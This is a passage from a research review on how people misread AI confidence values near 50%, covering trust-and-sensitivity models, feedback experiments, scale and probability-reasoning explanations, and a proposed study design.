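Li and Steyvers call b baseline trust and w confidence sensitivity. Someone who takes every value literally has b = 0 and w = 1. A positive b raises the perceived accuracy at every displayed value. If w is between 0 and 1, the person responds to differences in confidence, but too weakly. If w is 0, the person ignores the confidence value, and if w is negative, they trust the AI less the more confident it is.

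In *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, Zhang and Maloney (2012) found that lines of this kind describe how people distort probabilities and frequencies in many tasks, including estimating frequencies by eye or from memory and making decisions under risk.

At the start of the experiment, the estimates were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A displayed confidence of 52% has log-odds of 0.08, so the perceived accuracy in log-odds is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.08, or about 0.66. This corresponds to a perceived accuracy of 66%.

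| Displayed confidence | Perceived accuracy at the start | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | +15 |
| 52% | 66% | +14 |
| 60% | 71% | +11 |
| 75% | 80% | +5 |
| 90% | 89% | −1 |

Among values of 50% and above, the over-reading is largest at 50% and disappears near 87%, where the line's output equals the displayed value. Above that point, people expect slightly less than the AI displays.

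Someone who sees 52% and expects 66 right answers in 100 expects 32 more right than wrong, but a calibrated 52% gives only four more. The error would be larger if they read 52% as a rescaled confidence, because they would then expect 76 right answers.

The same line can also describe someone who gives the displayed value a weight of 69% and gives the other 31% to a fixed expectation that the AI is right 87% of the time, since 0.60 equals 0.31 times the log-odds of 87%. This person may understand what 50% means but not believe it. People might expect a computer to be good at comparing numbers of dots, and on the first trial they had no evidence about this particular AI. If this interpretation is right, the result partly reflects trust in the AI and might be different for a system that people expect to perform badly.

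### What 50 rounds of feedback changed

To describe learning, Li and Steyvers adjust b and w after every trial, using a rule that Rescorla and Wagner developed to explain conditioning. The adjustments are proportional to the error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the probability of being right that the person expected. If that probability was 0.65, the error is 0.35 when the AI is right and −0.65 when it is wrong. The learning rates can differ between right and wrong answers.

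The starting values of b were almost the same in all four conditions, as expected, since people could not yet know which AI they had. By the last trial, the values differed widely. The last column shows the perceived accuracy that each final b implies at a displayed confidence of 50%, where w has no effect.

| Condition | b on trial 1 | b on trial 50 | 50% read as, on trial 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
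| Standard | 0.61 | 0.27 | 57% |
| Overconfident | 0.62 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Underconfident | 0.57 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Reversed | 0.60 | 0.45 | 61% |

People facing a biased AI therefore changed their reading of 50% a great deal, and they learned more from the outcomes that exposed the bias. With the overconfident AI, b moved faster after wrong answers (a learning rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it moved faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14).

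The standard condition matters most here because its AI had no bias to correct. The share of correct judgements rose from 62% to 86%, but little of that improvement can have come from values near 50%. If an AI is right 52% of the time when it shows 52%, people who see only that number can do no better than 52% at predicting whether it is right. After 50 rounds of immediate feedback, people still read 50% as about 57%, so about half of the original error remained.

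Confidence sensitivity (w) changed more. In the standard, overconfident and underconfident conditions, it started between 0.45 and 0.65 and ended between 2.7 and 2.9. With b = 0.27 and w = 2.8, the model gives a perceived accuracy of 62% for a displayed 52%, and 80% for a displayed 60%. At the start, it gave 71% for a displayed 60%. The early and late lines cross at a displayed value of about 54%. Taken literally, this means that feedback in the standard condition reduced the over-reading only below 54% and made it worse at 60%. It's doubtful that people's beliefs changed in this way, because w also rises when people simply become more decisive.

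In the reversed condition, 44% of participants did not learn that high confidence was a bad sign. Their w ended at about 0.01, so they had come to ignore the confidence value rather than reverse it. Those who did learn adjusted w much faster, especially after wrong answers, where their learning rate was 0.50 compared with 0.015 for the others. The two groups adjusted b at similar rates. People seem to start with a strong assumption that two quantities rise together. *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding*, a study of how people learn the weights of objects, cites an estimate that people consider a rising straight-line relation about ten times as likely as a falling one. We can learn little about near-50% values from this condition because reversing the scale leaves 50% unchanged.

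### Whether 65% is a belief

Participants judged only whether the AI was right or wrong, so no single judgement could express a belief of 65%. The model estimates the belief from how often people say "right". This works if people who believe an answer has a 65% chance of being right say "right" 65% of the time.

Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching, and it is a poor strategy. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives an example in which one button pays off on 70% of trials and another on 30%. Always pressing the first button wins 70% of the time, while matching the probabilities wins only 58%. The paper disputes that people match by default.

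If some participants always chose the likelier answer, the model could show a misreading where there was none. Suppose 100 people all correctly believe that a displayed 52% means 52%. If 29 of them always say "right" and the other 71 say it 52% of the time, the group says "right" about 66% of the time, which is the model's figure at the start. If participants chose the likelier answer more often as the experiment went on, that would also explain why w became so steep. Someone who knows that 75% means 75% does best to say "right" every time, and in the model this would look like reading 75% as near-certainty.

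However, decisiveness cannot explain the whole result. Below 50%, it should make people say "right" less often than the displayed value, but the starting line shows a displayed 30% read as 50%. At exactly 50%, both answers are equally likely, so a decisive person has no reason to prefer "right". People must also have had a general tendency to say "right". They may have believed the AI was better than it claimed, or just had a habit of saying "right" when in doubt. Asking them directly would have distinguished these explanations.

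The 65% figure also depends on the assumption that the line is straight. The model estimates b from judgements at all displayed values, and 65% is the fitted line's value at a displayed confidence of 50%. If people treated 50% differently, for example because they recognised it as a coin toss, a straight line could miss a dip there. Li and Steyvers collected 10,000 judgements, so even a small share of them near 50% would be enough to count directly how often people said "right".

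People also varied widely in w, which had a standard deviation of 1.8, more than twice its mean. If w followed a bell curve, about a third of participants would have started with a negative value, trusting the AI less when it was more confident. A curve drawn at the average values therefore doesn't describe any particular person. This variation matters less near 50%, because w multiplies a number close to zero there. Raising or lowering w by one standard deviation moves the reading of 52% only between about 63% and 69%, but the reading of 90% between 14% and almost 100%. Differences in b would matter at 50%, because b alone determines the reading there.

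The scale may also have contributed, because participants saw many values below 50%, which made 50% a middling value. When no values fall below 50%, users might eventually notice that 52% is close to the minimum. However, people in the medical article study saw only a few labels, on a bar that also began at 0%. The experiment does not show which of these groups the 65% figure describes better.

### Feedback outside the experiment

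Feedback reduced the over-reading in the standard condition, so it may be a remedy. But participants practised the same judgement 50 times in a single session and learned the outcome immediately. Other experiments suggest that feedback helps less in less favourable conditions.

Seeing outcomes may not be enough if people do not practise using the confidence values themselves. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched pairs of advisers, presented as human, decide 120 times which of two pictures showed a certain alien. The right answer appeared after each decision. Participants then bet, without feedback, on new pictures they could not see. They relied on the advisers, who now always disagreed.

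In one pairing, the advisers were equally accurate but one understated its confidence. To correct for this, participants should have followed that adviser even when it was up to 15 points less confident than the other. Instead they slightly favoured the other adviser. In another pairing, one adviser overstated its confidence, and participants on average did not correct for it. They had been paying attention, because when two advisers were equally confident but one was more accurate, they gave the more accurate one an advantage of about 13 points, close to the ideal 15. The centre of the advisers' scale was labelled "I don't know" instead of with a number, so the study does not show how people read "50%".

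Without feedback, people may not adjust at all to how accurate an AI is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students reasoning questions with two possible answers. An AI assistant argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was confident about. When students had seen the right answer after each question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. When they had not, the assistants persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

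The pattern was similar when the assistant gave a one-line hint, which is closer to a label on a screen. With feedback, 25% followed the hint from the reliable assistant and 6% followed the hint from the unreliable one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Jones and colleagues also conclude that trust starts high and falls when people see mistakes, which fits the positive b at the start of the dot experiment. In another of their experiments, one assistant was right on two of the first four questions, no better than a coin toss. Students saw this record, yet the assistant persuaded 80% of them to change their answer to the fifth question. They had been unsure of that answer, and the assistant's arguments may have influenced them more than its record. None of these experiments varied a displayed confidence value, so they are evidence about feedback in general, not about how people read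 50%.

Beliefs that people report also move less smoothly than b and w do in the model. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI was right and then stated how accurate they expected it to be. In 67% of cases, the stated belief did not change. Some of these people's beliefs may have changed too little to report. Under one of the paper's settings for ideal learning, a person who expects 70% accuracy and sees one right answer should move only to 73%, and rounding could easily hide that change. The stated beliefs were about the AI's overall accuracy, and nobody has asked people to report, trial by trial, what they think a confidence value of 52% means.

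Learning that confidence values are wrong can also make people trust the AI's answers less. In the study with photos of three cities, Li and colleagues told a second group of participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of them recognised the problem, compared with just over a quarter of those without this help. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, and those with the overconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. The help did not improve their final decisions. Similarly, in a yes-or-no decision, someone who learns to discount 52% might then discount 90% as well.

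Most users get far less feedback than any of these participants did. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an AI about things they do not know, and that the outcome may come late, depend on many other causes or never become clear. Someone searching the medical literature can check a "surgery" label only by reading enough of the article to judge it without the label. Readers are most likely to do that for the articles they keep, so they would rarely learn which of the labels they rejected were correct.

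## Why a value just above 50% can look like support

People may read too much into values near 50% because they misjudge where the scale starts, treat the likelier answer as settled, or trust the system more than its number warrants. These causes can act together, but they need different remedies. Redrawing the confidence bar, for example, helps only people who misread the scale.

Studies of AI confidence values have measured trust and how strongly people respond to differences in confidence. The evidence for the other explanations comes from general psychology studies in which people stated their own confidence, answered surveys or solved reasoning problems.

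### A scale that seems to start at 0%

A half-full bar looks like half of the possible confidence. Someone who takes 0% to mean "no idea" reads a displayed value c as a chance of 0.5 + c/2 that the answer is right, so they read 52% as 76% and 75% as 88%.

People often rate their own confidence on such a scale. Campbell (2024), in *Elicitations of Confidence*, asked people which of two images had more dots, then had them rate their confidence in that choice on a slider from 0% to 100%. With two options, values below 50% make no sense, yet 31% of the answers from 123 undergraduates were below 50%, as were 15% of those from 354 online workers with high approval ratings. On the hardest question, 80 dots against 82, the shares were 45% and 21%.

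Most of these answers were deliberate. In a smaller study, 20 out of 100 people gave a value below 50% on the hardest question. Campbell told them that their number implied the other image was more likely to be right, but 17 said they had meant the number they gave, and 16 kept their choice of image. One explained that "0% would mean I have no idea". On that scale, 52% is about halfway between having no idea and being certain, so an AI showing 52% would seem fairly sure.

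People seem to understand the chances better when the task is plainly a coin toss. When Campbell asked the online workers to call a coin toss and rate their confidence in the same way, their answers were on average less than five points from 50%. One participant in the smaller study accepted that the chance of being right should be at least 50%, but saw this as slightly different from "confidence". The word may contribute to the misreading, since it can refer to a feeling that starts at zero.

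People also judge other forecasters by how high their numbers are. Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince found that people considered a forecaster more confident after a forecast of 70% that a team would win than after one of 30% (abstract quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence*, 2015). If there are no draws, the two forecasts are equally far from a coin toss.

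The dot experiment by Li and Steyvers suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Someone who takes 0% to mean "no idea" should read a displayed 10% as weak support, with a 55% chance that the AI is right. But according to the average line at the start of the experiment, people read 10% as 29%, so they mostly took very low values as a sign that the AI was wrong. However, the AI in that experiment often showed values below 50%, which could have made people question where the scale started. Users of the bar in the medical article study saw no such values.

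### Treating the likelier answer as true

A reader may also understand that 52% is uncertain but then reason as if the label were true. In *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) report eight studies in which participants accepted that the less plausible of two hypotheses might be true, but ignored it when they used the hypotheses to predict something else. The title refers to treating an uncertain belief as simply true or false in further reasoning.

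Suppose 80% of articles about surgery report complication rates and 10% of other articles do. An article with a 52% chance of being about surgery then has a 46% chance of reporting them (0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.1). If the chance of being about surgery is 75%, the chance of reporting them is about 63%. A reader who assumes the article is about surgery expects 80% in both cases.

In one of these experiments, described in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), participants read that a lake had a 65% chance of containing one kind of snail and a 35% chance of containing another. They also read that each kind "usually" or "occasionally" came with a growth of bacteria, and they estimated the probability of that growth. In another version, participants made their own estimates of the probabilities of the two explanations for a loss of fish and crayfish, which came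 to about 66% and 34%. A third version gave the 65% and 35% and also told participants that "usually" meant about 80% and "occasionally" about 20%.

| Average estimate of the probability of bacteria | Both causes "occasionally" | Only the likelier cause "usually" | Only the less likely cause "usually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants judged the causes' probabilities themselves | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| Participants were told 65% and 35% | 66 | 71 | 61 |
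| The same, with numbers for "usually" and "occasionally" | 34 | 65 | 48 |
| Correct answers for the version with all the numbers | 20 | 59 | 41 |

The last column should be higher than the first, because there is about a one-in-three chance that the less likely cause is present. It was higher only when participants had all the numbers, in which case they gave the less likely cause 45% as much influence as the likelier one, close to the correct 54%. A confidence display usually provides only one of the numbers a reader needs. For example, it shows the chance that an article is about surgery, but not how often surgery articles contain what the reader is looking for.

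However, digitization is a poor match for the misreading that Qu and colleagues reported. When asked directly, the participants who were told 65% repeated it almost exactly. So people who digitize should be able to explain 52% correctly and make mistakes only when they use the label. They would also treat the label as true, which is a stronger reading than "somewhat confident".

It is also unclear whether people digitize so close to a tie. Johnson and colleagues suggest that practising with two equally likely possibilities, neither of which can be ignored, might lead people to consider both. In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked 279 students to classify 20 of their own beliefs as simply true or as true with some probability. The less extreme a belief was, the more likely students were to call it probabilistic, so a belief held at 52% should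 be among the least likely to be called simply true. However, the students were classifying beliefs rather than drawing conclusions from them.

### What people mean by "fifty-fifty"

People sometimes say "50%" without meaning a probability. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined surveys in which suspiciously many people had answered 50 when asked about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Their two studies indicated that some people used the number to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of having no idea. The excess of 50s disappeared when people answered on a scale with explicit response options instead of answering an open-ended question.

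Later work treated these answers as a problem of translating between words and numbers. *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) studied what makes the excess of 50s larger or smaller. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) looked at how analysts could redistribute the excess answers. It distinguishes a true probability of 50% from the phrase "fifty-fifty", which expresses a lack of knowledge.

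This research studied people who answer "50", not people who read it on a screen. If people read "50" the way they use it, they would probably take an AI's "50%" to mean "I don't know". That would be roughly right in a yes-or-no decision where both answers are equally common.

"Fifty-fifty" is a familiar way to admit ignorance, but the phrase doesn't fit 52%, and such an exact figure can look like the result of a measurement. People might therefore read 50% correctly and read too much into 51% or 52%. But this only explains why they might not misread 50% itself. Something else, such as a mistaken idea of the scale, would have to make 52% look like moderate support.

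The two AI experiments that could have shown such a break rounded confidence too coarsely to do so. Li and Steyvers rounded to the nearest 10%, so none of their participants saw 52%, and the model's result for 52% is an interpolation. Zhang and colleagues rounded to whole numbers out of ten, so they presented 52% confidence as the model being correct "5 times out of 10" on similar people.

### Trust in the system and weak sensitivity to its numbers

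People may accept an answer with 52% confidence simply because they tend to accept the system's answers. In the medical article study, participants accepted about 58% of the labels with or without the confidence values, although only half of the labels were right.

The dot experiment shows a similar tendency. In the first ten trials with the standard AI, participants said "right" for 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Since it was right half the time, they said "right" about 60% of the time overall. With the reversed AI, whose wrong answers came with higher confidence, they said "right" for 51% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, again about 60% overall. Participants therefore leaned towards "right" by about the same amount with both AIs.

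With the starting estimates from Li and Steyvers's model (b = 0.60 for baseline trust and w = 0.69 for confidence sensitivity), we can calculate what baseline trust and weak sensitivity would each do alone:

| What differs from a literal reading | 52% read as | 75% read as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (b = 0, w = 1) | 52% | 75% |
| Baseline trust only (b = 0.60, w = 1) | 66% | 85% |
| Weak sensitivity only (b = 0, w = 0.69) | 51% | 68% |
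| Both (b = 0.60, w = 0.69) | 66% | 80% |

Baseline trust accounts for all of the over-reading at 52%. Weak sensitivity would slightly reduce the over-reading, because it pulls every reading towards 50% when b is zero. It can make 52% look like support only if it pulls readings towards a high expectation of the AI instead of towards 50%.

But b may reflect more than trust, because a participant who thought 50% meant "half sure" would also raise b. The calculation therefore rules out weak sensitivity as a sufficient cause, but it doesn't show that trust is the cause.

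Other evidence on sensitivity is mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when the researchers adjusted a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks. This suggests that people distort even accurate values in predictable ways. In the usual form of prospect theory, however, people underweight a 50% chance, giving it slightly less than half the weight of a certainty. Qu and colleagues thought that people might see differences between mid-range values as large.

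Zhang and colleagues' income experiment also tests whether people lean towards agreeing with the AI, because only some of the 72 participants saw its confidence. Those who did not see it switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Compared with them, those who saw it switched more often when it was above 80% and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. Showing a low value therefore did not make the AI more persuasive than showing none.

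People could still have read too much into the low values. Feedback had shown participants that the AI was right about three times in four, so a value of 5 or 6 out of 10 should have lowered their trust considerably. The small drop would fit with their reading 55% as about 68%, the figure that Li and Steyvers's starting line gives. The drop could also have been small because participants had little faith in their own answers, since the cases that were hard for the AI were hard for people too.

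### Where the predictions differ

Three comparisons would help separate the explanations: 52% with 75%, a bar starting at 0% with one starting at 50%, and 49% with 51%.

In the last comparison, the probability of surgery rises from 49% to 51%, so a screen that shows an answer would change from "not surgery, 51%" to "surgery, 51%". People who tend to agree with the system would then change their answer, whatever they thought of the number. The screen should therefore show only the probability that the article is about surgery, without an answer. A jump in "surgery" responses would then suggest that people treat whichever possibility is likelier as true.

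| Explanation | 52% compared with 75% | Bar starting at 50% | From 49% to 51%, with no answer shown | Source of the main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scale seems to start at 0% | Both too high, but still different | Removes the misreading | Smooth change | People's own confidence |
| The likelier answer counts as true | Alike in further reasoning | Little effect | Jump | Reasoning problems |
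| "Fifty-fifty" means "no idea" | No prediction | Little effect | 50% stands out from both | Surveys about risks |
| People lean towards agreement | Both too high, but still different | Little effect | Smooth change | AI confidence values |
| People are weakly sensitive to differences | Too similar | Little effect | Almost no change | AI confidence values |

A bar that starts at 50% is almost empty at 52%, which might put people off the answer even if they had never misunderstood the original scale. Results from such a bar would therefore be strong evidence about the scale only if people still read higher values correctly.

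### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could show people a topic label without the article and randomly assign each person to one of four screens:

- an answer with a bar from 0% to 100%
- an answer with a bar from 50% to 100%
- an answer with no confidence value
- the probability of "surgery", with no answer

The bars would show exact values such as 50%, 51%, 52%, 60%, 75% and 90%, and the probability screen would also include 45% and 49%. Participants would get no feedback, since it could change how they interpret the values during the experiment.

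Each participant would answer two questions about each case. The first would ask how many of 100 such labels they expected to be right. On the probability screen, it would instead ask how many of 100 such articles they expected to be about surgery. The second would ask how likely the article was to report complication rates, given that surgery articles "usually" do and other articles "occasionally" do. The researchers should not replace these words with percentages, because percentages largely removed digitization in the snail experiment.

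To score the second question, the researchers would also ask about an article that is certainly about surgery and one that certainly is not. Suppose someone answers 80 for the first, 20 for the second, and 74 for an article labelled "surgery, 52%". The weight they give to "surgery" is (74 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.9. Someone who used the 52% correctly would have given it a weight of 0.52 and answered about 51.

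If people answered "52" to the first question but gave "surgery" a weight near 1 in the second, they would be digitizing. If their answers to the first question were too high only with the bar from 0% to 100%, the scale would be the likely cause. If they read 50% correctly but their answers jumped at 51%, that would support the "fifty-fifty" explanation. If they treated 52% and 75% as nearly the same even in the first question, they would be weakly sensitive to the difference.

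Testing the effect of trust requires one more comparison, because trust could raise the readings on both bars. The researchers could tell half of each group that the system came from an experienced medical library and the other half that it was a student's first project. If people over-read both bars less when told the system was a student's, trust would explain at least part of the over-reading. The group without confidence values would show how much people believe the label alone.

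The experiment would not have to be very large. If individual answers varied by about 20 points, as they did in the snail experiments, 200 people per screen would give a standard error of two points for the difference between two screens. That is much smaller than the over-reading at 52% in Li and Steyvers's model, which is about 14 points.

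## What the misreading does to a person who disagrees with the system

Suppose a reader skims an article and is 70% sure it is not about surgery, but the search tool labels it "surgery" with a confidence value of 52%. That value should barely lower the reader's confidence, but a reader who mistakes it for moderate support for the label can lose most of that confidence or even switch answers.

### How far 52% should move someone

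If "yes" and "no" cases are equally common, and the reader and the tool are both calibrated and rely on independent clues, we can combine their judgments by adding their log-odds. The reader's 70% confidence in "no" gives log-odds of 0.85 in favour of "no", and the tool's 52% confidence in "yes" gives 0.08 in favour of "yes". The result is 0.77 in favour of "no", which is a probability of 68%.

If the reader takes 52% to mean 65%, roughly what Li and Steyvers's model estimates for people new to an AI, the value counts for 0.62 in log-odds instead of 0.08. The reader ends up only 56% sure that the article is not about surgery. If the reader takes 52% to mean 70%, it cancels their own view. Someone who reads a half-full bar as half of full confidence takes 52% to mean 76%, and ends up 58% sure that the article *is* about surgery.

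| Sure of "no" before seeing the label | After reading 52% correctly | After reading it as 65% | After reading it as 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 40% | 28% |
| 60% | 58% | 45% | 32% |
| 70% | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| 80% | 79% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 89% | 83% | 74% |

Wherever the table shows less than 50%, the reader has changed their answer because they think the system's value is higher than their own confidence. People who read 52% correctly should therefore change their answer only if they were less than 52% sure, but those who read it as 65% will do so if they were less than 65% sure.

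A reader who was 60% sure of "no" and switches to "yes" to match the tool will be right 42 times in 100, instead of the 58 they would have got right by keeping their answer. A reader who was almost 65% sure loses about 26 right answers in 100 by switching. Ignoring the tool does much less harm, since even a reader with no view who says "no" despite the label loses only four right answers in 100.

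The harm from deferring to the tool depends on how good the reader's own judgement is. If people who feel 60% sure of "no" are right only 52% of the time, then "yes" and "no" are equally likely when the tool shows "yes, 52%", and deferring to it doesn't make a wrong answer more likely.

### When both rely on the same clues

The reader and the tool have usually looked at the same text, so their clues are not independent. To combine their views correctly, the reader should count shared clues only once:

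combined log-odds = reader's log-odds + tool's log-odds − log-odds of the shared clues.

If the reader and the tool share a clue that favours "no" by 0.4, the reader's 0.85 and the tool's −0.08 both include it, so the combined value is 0.85 − 0.08 − 0.4 = 0.37, or 59% for "no". If the shared clue favours "yes" by 0.4, the combined value is 0.85 − 0.08 + 0.4 = 1.17, or 76% for "no". In that case, the tool's "yes" should make the reader more sure of "no". The tool had the same clue for "surgery" and still barely got past 50%, so it must have used evidence against "surgery" that the reader had missed.

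In the most extreme case, the tool has already used everything the reader noticed. Its 52% then accounts for the reader's reasons for saying "no", so the reader should adopt that value. A value near 50% can therefore be a good reason to give up a 70% belief, but only if the reader knows that the tool has weighted the same clues properly.

Professionals find this difficult too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate from X-rays the probability that patients had certain chest conditions. They showed an AI's probabilities with some of the X-rays, and measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Predictions close to 0% helped them, while uncertain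 predictions made their diagnoses worse.

When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although someone who combined the same information correctly would have lowered them. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, when both weights should have been 1. They also treated their reading and the AI's evidence as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

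The low base rate helps explain why the estimates rose. The specialists found the conditions in about 15% of cases, so a calibrated AI value of 40% is, on its own, evidence that a condition is present. With the estimated weights, a radiologist who thinks a condition has a 10% probability and then sees 40% moves to about 17%. But if the AI's value was based on a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, the radiologist is counting the shadow twice. In 22.5% of the assessments, using the AI's value correctly would have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction from treating it as independent evidence.

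The radiologists therefore deferred to uncertain predictions, but deferring is not the same as misreading a value near 50%. At a base rate of 15%, a calibrated 50% has a likelihood ratio of about six, so it is evidence for the condition. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, 50% is no evidence either way, and a weight of 0.26 would make 52% count for even less than it should. The model also has no equivalent of the baseline trust in Li and Steyvers's model, so it can't show whether radiologists treat a value as support when it provides none.

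### Whether low values make people accept wrong answers

Researchers often use the agreement rate to measure how often people give way to the system, but this rate includes cases in which the person agreed from the start. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the system's answer.

How often people end up agreeing with an AI can differ a lot from how often they switch to its answer after disagreeing. In the 2025 income experiment by Li and colleagues, 90 people gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 88% of cases, but in 69% they had agreed all along. When they had first disagreed, they switched at least 62% of the time. The AI's average confidence was about 80%, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of values near 50%.

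In their 2021 film study, Qu and colleagues measured agreement with the system but did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them the system's. Each of the 200 participants read 40 plot summaries, ten with each version of the screen. The system had assigned every film two or three genres, and participants were to accept them only if they all fitted. For half the films, at least one genre was wrong.

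| Screen | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Share of wrong combinations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither aid | 57.7% | 73.3% | 66% |
| Confidence values only | 57.7% | 74.3% | 67% |
| Highlighted sentences only | 60.4% | 69.7% | 59% |
| Both aids | 62.2% | 71.0% | 59% |

Showing only the confidence values did not measurably change accuracy or agreement. Each row covers 2,000 decisions, so chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.4 points between two agreement rates. The values did make participants feel more confident in their decisions.

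This is evidence against a large effect of the misreading on acceptance, but it doesn't show that people read the values well. People shown the values still accepted two-thirds of the wrong combinations. The values covered the whole range above 50%, so the averages could hide opposite effects at low and high values, as in the medical article study.

The question about several genres at once adds another difficulty. If two independent genres each have a 55% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is only 30% (0.55 × 0.55). With three, it is 17%. Two independent genres must each reach about 71% before the combination is more likely right than wrong. Real genres are often related, and depending on how, the chance that both 55% genres are right could be anywhere from 10% to 55%.

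A participant could therefore understand each 55% perfectly and still accept the film, because both bars are past halfway and it's easy to miss that they must be combined. So we can't take the high agreement rate as a sign that people misread the individual values.

Some results suggest that the confidence values made people slightly more sceptical where they had most reason to be. Participants found mysteries, period pieces, fantasy films and war films hardest, with accuracy between 35% and 44% without the aids. Accuracy on these films was two to four points higher with the confidence values alone, while accuracy on the other films fell slightly. But accuracy differed statistically significantly between versions of the screen only for period pieces, and that result also reflects the highlighting.

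The participants also used the values to decide what to check. They concentrated their sentence highlighting on particular genres more when they could see the values than when they could not. Qu and colleagues do not report whether these were the genres with the lowest values.

The 2020 income experiment by Zhang and colleagues recorded people's own answers first, and the small drop in switching below 60% is weak evidence that people gave way less. Over the whole range from 50% to 80%, however, showing the confidence value made little difference. There is also little data on low values. Only 18 participants saw both the AI's answer and its confidence, and each judged eight cases in the range from 50% to 60%. Of those 144 cases, only the ones where the person and the AI disagreed count towards the switch rate. Another 18 participants saw the confidence but not the answer, and chose whether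 to leave the decision to the AI. Their reluctance to do so at low values shows caution about the AI, but they could not see whether it disagreed with them.

### How sure people were to begin with

In the worked example, misreading 52% as 65% reverses the answers only of people who were less than 65% sure. People behave this way only if they consider their own confidence when the system contradicts them.

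In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that students who disagreed with an AI were more likely to adopt its answer when they were less confident in their own. The 27 students chose one of eight possible answers to each visual puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, the odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence. Students adopted it 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest.

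Based on the percentages Cohen and colleagues report, the AI was right in about 52% of these disagreements. With eight options, that is a strong reason to follow the AI, because the student could be right in at most 48% of them and often both were wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, the student would be right in the other 48%, so the two would be almost equally likely to be right. The students were told only that the AI was about 76% accurate and saw no confidence values for individual answers, so the experiment is evidence about the effect of their own confidence, not about how people read a value of 52%.

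A study of beliefs seems at first to show the opposite. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photo was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without a percentage, and could revise their estimates. They revised them most when the AI contradicted a belief they had been almost certain of, and less when they had been unsure.

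That is the opposite of how ordinary evidence should affect an estimate. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time for both age groups. If it answers "over 21", someone who put the chance of that at 50% should raise it to 75%, while someone who put it at 5% should raise it only to 14%. The participants apparently did not treat the AI's verdict as a fixed amount of evidence.

The two findings are compatible because a large change in belief doesn't always change the answer. Someone who goes from 5% to 30% sure that a person is at least 21 still answers "under 21", but a smaller change from 45% to 55% reverses the answer. In a disagreement, confident people may therefore lose more confidence while unsure people change their answers more often.

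In 98% of cases, participants in the photo study either moved towards the AI's verdict or did not move at all. But "more likely over 21" is true whether the AI's confidence is 51% or 99%, and Kovach and colleagues did not test whether people would have moved less if they had seen 51%.

An AI's confidence can also affect how sure people feel in general. In the 2025 income experiment, Li and colleagues had 270 people answer 40 questions alone, 40 with the AI and 40 alone again. People's average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average of about 80%, and some of this change remained when they answered alone again. Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident. Telling people immediately whether their answers were right weakened the effect. But all the participants saw the AI's confidence, so practice could explain part of the change.

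If people copy the level of confidence they see, a system that often shows values near 50% might make them doubt their own judgement. Our reader might go from "no, 70%" to "no, 61%", halfway to the tool's 52%, without treating the tool's label as evidence that the article is about surgery. When the reader and the tool disagree, this drop in confidence would look much like the misreading.

The two effects push the person's confidence in opposite directions when the system agrees with the person. Suppose the tool says "not surgery, 52%" to the reader who is already 70% sure of "no". A correct reading raises the reader's confidence to 72%, and misreading the value as 65% raises it to 81%. Copying the tool's level of confidence would lower the reader's confidence below 70%. The income experiment doesn't show which happens at 52%, because the AI's confidence had a standard deviation of about 10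 points around its average of 80%, so values that low must have been rare.

### Which mistake costs more

When a person and a system disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. So whichever is right more often over a set of cases is also right in more of the disagreements. Whether the person should defer to the system depends on which of them is more accurate on that kind of case, and a confidence value indicates only the system's accuracy.

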